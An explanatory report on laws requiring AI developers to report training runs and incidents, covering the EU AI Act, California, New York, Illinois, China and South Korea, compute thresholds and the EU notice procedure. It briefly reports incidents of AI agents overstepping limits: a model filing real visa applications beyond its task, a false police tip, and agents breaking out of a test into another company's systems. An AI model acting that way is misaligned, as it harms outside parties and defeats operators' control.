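# National laws compelling AI developers to report incidents and training runs

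## The two kinds of reporting duty and the laws that impose them

Since the early 2020s, several governments have required the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models to make one or both of two kinds of report to a public authority. Developers file a training-run notification when they are training, or will train, a model above a size threshold. They file an incident report when something has gone wrong with a model, for instance when it has injured people or escaped its developer's control. The European Union requires both. California, New York and Illinois require only incident reports. A US federal order required notifications until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. China and South Korea require filings that don't fit neatly into either category.

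All of these laws use a few of the same technical terms. A modern AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples from an enormous body of text or other data through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the biggest developers to publish how they guard unreleased weights against theft.

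Lawmakers gauge the size of a model by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations used to train it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOPs, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many, and developers finish in months only because they run many thousands of specialised chips in parallel. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is less reliable as a measure of how dangerous the model is. But it is practical to use in law because a developer has to plan and pay for the computing beforehand, and so can usually work out before training starts whether a law will apply.

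The laws apply to general-purpose models, where a single model can draft a contract, write software and answer chemistry questions. SB 53 calls these "foundation models" and sets three conditions: broad training data, generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. A chess program would not meet the definition, regardless of how much computing was used to build it.

Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A model used only internally therefore doesn't trigger the public transparency report that the law requires at release, even if the company's engineers use it every day.

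A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model whose task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and whether they could have caused serious harm is debatable. Voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The guidance uses "near-miss" for events that fall short of a control incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.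 The visa filings therefore look like a full incident under this guidance, though they might not count at all under a definition based on injury.

### What a government learns from each

A government that received only training-run notifications would know which companies were building the largest models and roughly how large each model was. If the deadline fell early enough, it would know this before the models were finished. Developers would have to notify the government even if nothing had gone wrong, and doing so would take little judgment beyond arithmetic. Officials could use the information to decide which models to test and which companies to question before a release, but they would learn almost nothing about how the models behave. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do and how reliably they follow instructions, and the developer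 doesn't know much about either when training starts.

Incident reports cover behaviour. Hoefer argues that, over time, a collection of them can show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in testing but rarely lead to harm. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 in a similar way. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The paper describes the law as a way out of this dilemma because it generates evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on.

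Incident reports are limited because they arrive after the event, and only if the developer notices the event and decides that it qualifies. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, according to Hoefer, and the police heard about it in early October. SB 53 counts its reporting deadline from discovery, and a deadline counted that way would have started running about two months after the tip.

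An authority that receives no incident reports in a year can't tell whether the year was safe or companies failed to notice or report incidents. It can judge better if it also receives notifications of training runs, which show how many large models exist and who is running them.

### The laws in early December 2026

The table lists the main laws. "Signed" includes formal issue or promulgation where no head of government signs.

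| Law | Signed | In force | Receiving authority | Duties imposed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Training-run notification and incident report | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Incident report | In force |
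| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final form 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services (DFS) | Incident report | Awaiting start; registration portal open |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Incident report | Awaiting start |
| China, algorithm and generative AI filing rules | 31 December 2021; 10 July 2023 | 1 March 2022; 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Neither in full: a filing tied to public services, and reports of illegal content | In force |
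| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Neither as such: a submission on safety measures for the largest models | In force |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 30 October 2023 | Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Training-run notification | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |

Of these laws, only the EU's still requires a developer to notify an authority that it is training a large model. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has started.

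The three states do get some information by other routes. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk (roughly, mass casualties or enormous property damage) from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. New York and Illinois have copied the requirement. An official could infer from a summary that an unreleased model exists, but the duty covers only the larger companies and only the assessments they have made.

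New York also requires large frontier developers to register. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), each must file a statement with its names and addresses and, if it is privately held, every owner of 5% or more. The statement does not cover what the developer is training. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. A new unit within DFS, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), runs the portal.

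The United States has no federal equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older rules cover some cases, such as the securities rule that requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but the agency guidance that followed was voluntary. Several bills in Congress would make incident reporting compulsory, but none had become law as of late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

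### How three states came to share a text

California's first attempt was a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as its milder successor. After the veto, a state working group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the source of the "trust but verify" idea that companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims. Newsom then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

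By then, New York's legislature had passed a different kind of law. The RAISE Act of June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had itself found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if she did not get it. The RAISE Act has two signing dates because the dispute was settled by chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs the bill as passed and the legislature then enacts the changes the two sides have agreed on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's memorandum of December 2025, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment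 she signed in March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the negotiations removed the bill's ban on releasing unsafe models and its coverage of "distilled" models, small ones that learn by imitating a larger one. They also cut maximum fines to a tenth of the original figures. Legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California, and the final law has a dedicated office that developers fund through an annual assessment. These two provisions may matter more to a reporting regime than the lost ban, since they affect how soon reports arrive and whether anyone has the staff to read them.

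Mandatory outside audits had dropped out of the New York bill even earlier, and California's law never contained them, although the California working group had recommended third-party audits. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits, the first such requirement in the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law on the same core template. The law takes its general structure from California and shares the 72-hour deadline with New York. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

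How long the template will last depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would in its original form bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a rewrite that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order is not a statute and the three laws still stand. Under SB 53, Cal OES may accept compliance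 with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting, provided the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

### Why the differences matter abroad

Ziosi expects many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm inside their borders. Most of them have no frontier developer at home and little leverage over developers elsewhere. An international body could collect the information for them, but without its own inspectors it would receive only what national authorities had the power to demand and were willing to share.

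That supply is uneven. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but California officials said the event fell below their state's threshold for a mandatory report. A body relying on California alone could not have counted on hearing of it. The gap is wider for training runs, because California, where most of the major developers are based, has no duty to notify. The EU does have one, and it covers foreign companies that put their models on the European market. An international body would therefore learn of a large Californian training run from the EU if the developer meant to sell in Europe, and would otherwise have to rely on the company to volunteer the information.

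## Which developers and models are covered

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, so a developer may have to notify the European Commission about a model that no American state's law covers. South Korea also uses 10^26 but adds other conditions, and China doesn't use a compute threshold.

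### Where each law draws its line

The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption because the underlying test is capability. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses compute as a proxy. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, can argue that its model lacks these capabilities despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and how many businesses use it.

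The EU uses a lower threshold to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Guidelines that the Commission published on 18 July 2025 set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A company whose model exceeds this threshold must document the model, but it has to notify the Commission only if the model is also in the systemic-risk category. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the consultation draft, published about three months earlier, had suggested 10^22. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

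The state laws instead define a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, regardless of its capabilities. The laws include integer operations because developers can do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the threshold to the earlier federal order that Trump rescinded.

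All three states then sort frontier developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a transparency report at release. Large frontier developers must also submit the internal-use summaries and publish a safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, "together with its affiliates". A research lab with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold, but an independent lab with revenue below it does not, even if it spends billions of investors' money on training.

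New York's original act avoided this gap by defining a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to a copy of the superseded text at CounselStack. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would bring back a spending test, extending the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, as PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports.

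South Korea's implementing decree for the AI Basic Act adds two conditions to its 10^26 compute threshold, so a developer could pass the threshold and still have no obligations. The system must also use the most advanced technology of its time, and the risk it poses must have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

Coverage under China's rules depends on the service rather than the model. The generative AI measures of 2023 require a filing from anyone who offers the public a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Rules from 2018 use the same phrase for forums, chat groups, live streams and other services that give people a channel for expression or could move them to act together. A public chatbot built on a small model could meet this test, but an enormous model used only by its developer's engineers would not.

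### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers and outside analysts usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

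Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was about this size. Such a model passes the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a bit more than a quarter of the way through its training.

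Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over both thresholds. N counts only active parameters because many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the rest do no arithmetic for that token. The training run passes 10^26 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than halfway through. But the developer is a frontier developer from the first day, in both New York and California, because it "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold.

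| Law | Line | Model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Model at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Over | Over |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 | Under | Over |
| South Korea | 10^26 plus further conditions | Under | Over on compute; the other conditions decide |
| China | No compute figure | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

The formula works well for the main training run but less well for later training. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing goes into generating attempts. The Commission's guidelines also accept an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within about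 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be slightly over the EU's threshold without knowing it.

### What counts toward the total

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53's compute total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York and Illinois have the same rule. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it later. The 400-billion-parameter model would need another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to cross it, nearly twice what its original training took. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, but a long programme of reinforcement learning over several versions might come close.

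The EU also counts compute cumulatively. The AI Act's preamble lists pre-training (the main run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count. Under the guidelines, any compute a provider uses to modify its own model after the main run is added to that model's total.

The European and Californian compute counts could differ on synthetic data, which one model generates so that a developer can train another model on it. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer has a model with 1 trillion active parameters generate 10 trillion tokens. This needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then trains a 100-billion-parameter model on those tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The training alone is below the EU's threshold, but including the synthetic data brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25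 FLOP, well above it.

In California, the developer could argue that generating data isn't training. That wouldn't change the result in this example, because both totals are far below 10^26, but it could determine whether the law covers a model near the threshold. New York's original act might have covered the smaller model under its rule on distilled models, which has since been deleted. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, that rule applied to distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million.

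### Companies that modify someone else's model

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if it makes a "significant change" to the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the 400-billion-parameter model and 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the trillion-parameter model.

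A company modifying a model often can't find out how much compute the original developer used. The guidelines then set the limit at a third of the legal threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this limit as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. This fallback is much stricter for the biggest models. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify the trillion-parameter model would be far below a third of the original compute if it knew that figure, but at three times the fallback limit if it didn't. Developers that keep their training compute secret can thus leave their customers with a heavier legal burden.

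A modifier's duties also depend on the original model. Someone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. The Future of Life Institute notes that someone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

The states have no one-third rule, and their definitions differ in a way that could affect companies that fine-tune models. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A small company that fine-tunes a large open model has used only a small fraction of that compute, so it appears to fall outside this definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks those words. It covers anyone who trains a frontier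 model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and its compute count includes the original training run.

Opponents of the Illinois bill raised this problem before it passed. One of them, Kudon, said in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that smaller companies adapting large open-source models "typically fall into that definition". This overstates what the text clearly requires, and the state may well interpret the text to mean what New York's law says. But the concern has more basis in Illinois than in the other two states. Even in Illinois, a company with revenue of $500 million or less would have only the basic duties.

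### Territorial reach and exemptions

Coverage under these laws doesn't depend on where a company has its headquarters. The EU's Act covers models placed on the European market. It can also cover models used inside the company, but the preamble excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Whether this exclusion applies to a model that writes much of its developer's software is debatable, since the software may itself be the product.

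The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A chatbot released to New Yorkers would surely be covered. A model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its California offices appears to fall outside the act, at least until an employee in New York starts working with it. SB 53 has no such clause, which matters little while most of the companies concerned are in California. South Korea's act extends to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. China's measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those provided from abroad.

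Exemptions for research are narrow in the United States. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. A Massachusetts university whose frontier model operated in New York would get no exemption. New York also exempts Empire AI, a publicly backed consortium that provides computing to the state's research institutions. California has no university exemption, and SB 315 had none when it passed the Illinois Senate.

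For now, this is mostly a theoretical concern. New York's original act set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million, which few universities could spend on one model. A model that a government laboratory or other public agency trained for itself would probably be outside both the New York and Illinois laws, because both define a "person" by listing private bodies and "any other nongovernmental organization".

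The EU exempts models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development. China's measures leave out companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese exclusion is broader because it also covers a commercial developer's unreleased models.

A model covered by the state laws stays covered if its developer releases the weights for anyone to download. In the EU, releasing the weights exempts the provider from some documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

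### New York's register of large developers

New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses and three contact people. A private company must also list its current owners and everyone who held 5% or more of it in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need list only holders of 50% or more, and many such companies have none. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner.

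DFS takes these filings through its RAISE Portal, where a company must confirm that the person filing is authorized to act for it. The department has also issued guidance. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers should submit their internal-use risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter unless the office has agreed to another schedule.

A company that fails to register faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty clause applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that when the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against companies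 that don't register would work.

The register may be useful mainly because the state must publish it, without the contact details. Nobody outside the companies currently has an official list of which developers exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require developers to file a similar statement and renew it annually. They must begin publishing safety frameworks a year later.

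New York could require more reporting without a new statute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes DFS's rulemaking power under the amended act as broad. The act allows the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, and its list of examples isn't exhaustive. A rule requiring developers to report new training runs would arguably qualify, although a developer could object that the legislature chose not to include such a duty.

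### Whether compute is a good trigger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. Developers can calculate it in advance, and because large runs are expensive, a compute threshold leaves out most small companies and academics. Outsiders can check a developer's reported compute to some extent against its chips, electricity use or cloud bills, whereas the results of capability tests depend heavily on who runs them and how hard they try. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny while relying on other evidence to choose safeguards.

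*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. Better data and training methods let developers get the same performance from less compute. A model can also do better on hard problems by using more compute when answering, which doesn't count as training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

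The opposite complaint is that fixed compute thresholds will soon cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper every year. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. These 90% ranges are wide partly because leading companies now seldom publish their training compute. The number of developers with duties is much smaller than the number of models, because one company may have a dozen models.

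Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether the law applied to it, because that would depend on a competitor's largest run, which might be secret.

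Lawmakers have provided for reviews of which developers and models the laws cover. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold as technology changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, though only the legislature can adopt them. According to Goodwin, the factors the department must weigh include whether developers can tell that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both factors favour a compute threshold over a test of capability or risk.

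The case for using a compute threshold is fairly strong for training-run notifications. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to spend some staff time filling in a form, and officials can decide afterwards whether the model deserves attention. Compute suits incident reporting less well, because a smaller model can also cause harm, particularly when its operator gives it access to other computer systems. The state duties apply only to incidents involving frontier models, so even the largest developer needn't report one that involves a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Illinois's act encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report those incidents.

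## Notifying the European Commission of a model in training

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or when it becomes known that it will. In practice the condition is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although a large enough modification of a model already classified as having systemic risk also counts. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act.

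### When the two weeks start

According to Recital 112, which explains this duty in the Act's preamble, developers should know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate the computing in advance. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to know earlier still, by estimating the model's total compute before the main training run starts, since they plan the computing before then. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is under, they must keep track of the compute they use, even after release, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold.

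Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify when a developer "knows". The date it signs a contract for enough chips would be a natural choice, but companies book computing for several projects at once and may not settle the size of a particular run until shortly before it begins. A developer that made its estimate the day before training could argue that it had until almost two weeks into the run to notify. The words "without delay" count against that reading, as does the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which explains that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

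It is also debatable whether the Act can apply to an unfinished model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The Commission reads the Act more broadly, treating a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the main training run and expecting notices from companies that are training a model they plan to put on the market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer, but the Commission seems to have the better argument, because the phrase "it becomes known that it will be met" would have very little effect if nobody owed a notice until release.

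The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected notices by 16 August for runs already planned or under way. Companies whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it should give the provider's compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. For the model described earlier, with 1 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate would be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so the true total could be between about 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the guidelines, providers file the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to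 the AI Office.

The description of the method could be more informative than the number. A provider that worked from its hardware might mention how many chips it plans to use and for how long, while one that worked from the model's design might give the number of parameters and tokens. But the guidelines call for a description of the approach, which a provider could probably give without disclosing every input.

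### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider whose model is over the threshold can still argue that it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. The provider has to send its arguments with the notice, and Article 52 allows for them only "exceptionally". The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If training hasn't finished, the provider can rely on forecasts of benchmark results, such as extrapolations from smaller models.

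The Commission strongly advises these providers to include any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, parameter count, training techniques and expected use of tools. A company that contests the classification may therefore tell the Commission far more about an unfinished model than one that accepts it.

The provider bears the burden of proof. Under its guidelines, the European Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption and consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission believes a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must keep assessing and reducing. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the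 Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

This procedure may get more use as computing gets cheaper. The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the provider of a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP will have a stronger case each year. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They doubted that the 10^25 threshold would stay appropriate for long. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

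### Designation without a notice

The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model over the threshold, the Commission can classify the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them.

When the Commission designates a model that is below the threshold, the provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal.

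A designation can also begin with an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. The panel will probably find it easier to spot a released model than a secret training run, because outsiders can test a released model and estimate its compute. Before release, the Commission would depend on leaks, its own questions to companies or its whistleblower tool.

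### Documents that arrive later

The Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation described in Annex XI, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training data, the compute and time used to train it, and its energy consumption. For a systemic-risk model, the documentation must also cover how the provider evaluated it. The AI Office receives the documentation only if it asks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies following the Code must complete the documentation before releasing the model in the EU and keep it for at least 10 years.

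The Code of Practice also requires companies to send two documents without being asked. One is a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The company must finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then send it within five business days. A company that has already filed a framework for an earlier model can update that one.

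The other document is a Model Report, which covers a single model. Companies send it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation. The Model Report describes the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must go through the Code's risk management process before a significant update as well as before a first release.

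The AI Office should learn what a model can do from the Model Report. By the time it receives the report, the company has finished most of the model's training and probably set a launch date, so officials have little time to raise any problem they find before the public can use the model.

### Who signed the Code

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter commits xAI to the framework and the Model Report, but it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

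Meta declined to sign the code of practice, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). It was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*.

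The duty to notify comes from the Act itself, so a company that hasn't signed the Code must file the same notice by the same deadline. It doesn't have to submit a Model Report, but the European Commission expects it to report what it is doing to comply and explain why that is enough. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how these companies work.

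### One run from booking to release

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code plans to train the trillion-parameter model in 2027 and sell it in Europe. This is its first systemic-risk model. The main run uses a steady 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day for 90 days, and later reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the AI Office learns |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer books the computing and estimates 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Nothing yet |
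| 25 January | The deadline for the notice | Who the developer is, its compute estimate and how it made the estimate |
| 1 March | The main run starts; the last day to send the framework | How the developer manages risk in general |
| 6 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing new |
| 30 May | The main run ends | Nothing new |
| June to August | Reinforcement learning and testing bring the total to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Nothing new unless it asks |
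| 1 September | The developer releases the model in the EU | The model's characteristics and risks, from a Model Report due before release; the Annex XI documentation if it asks |

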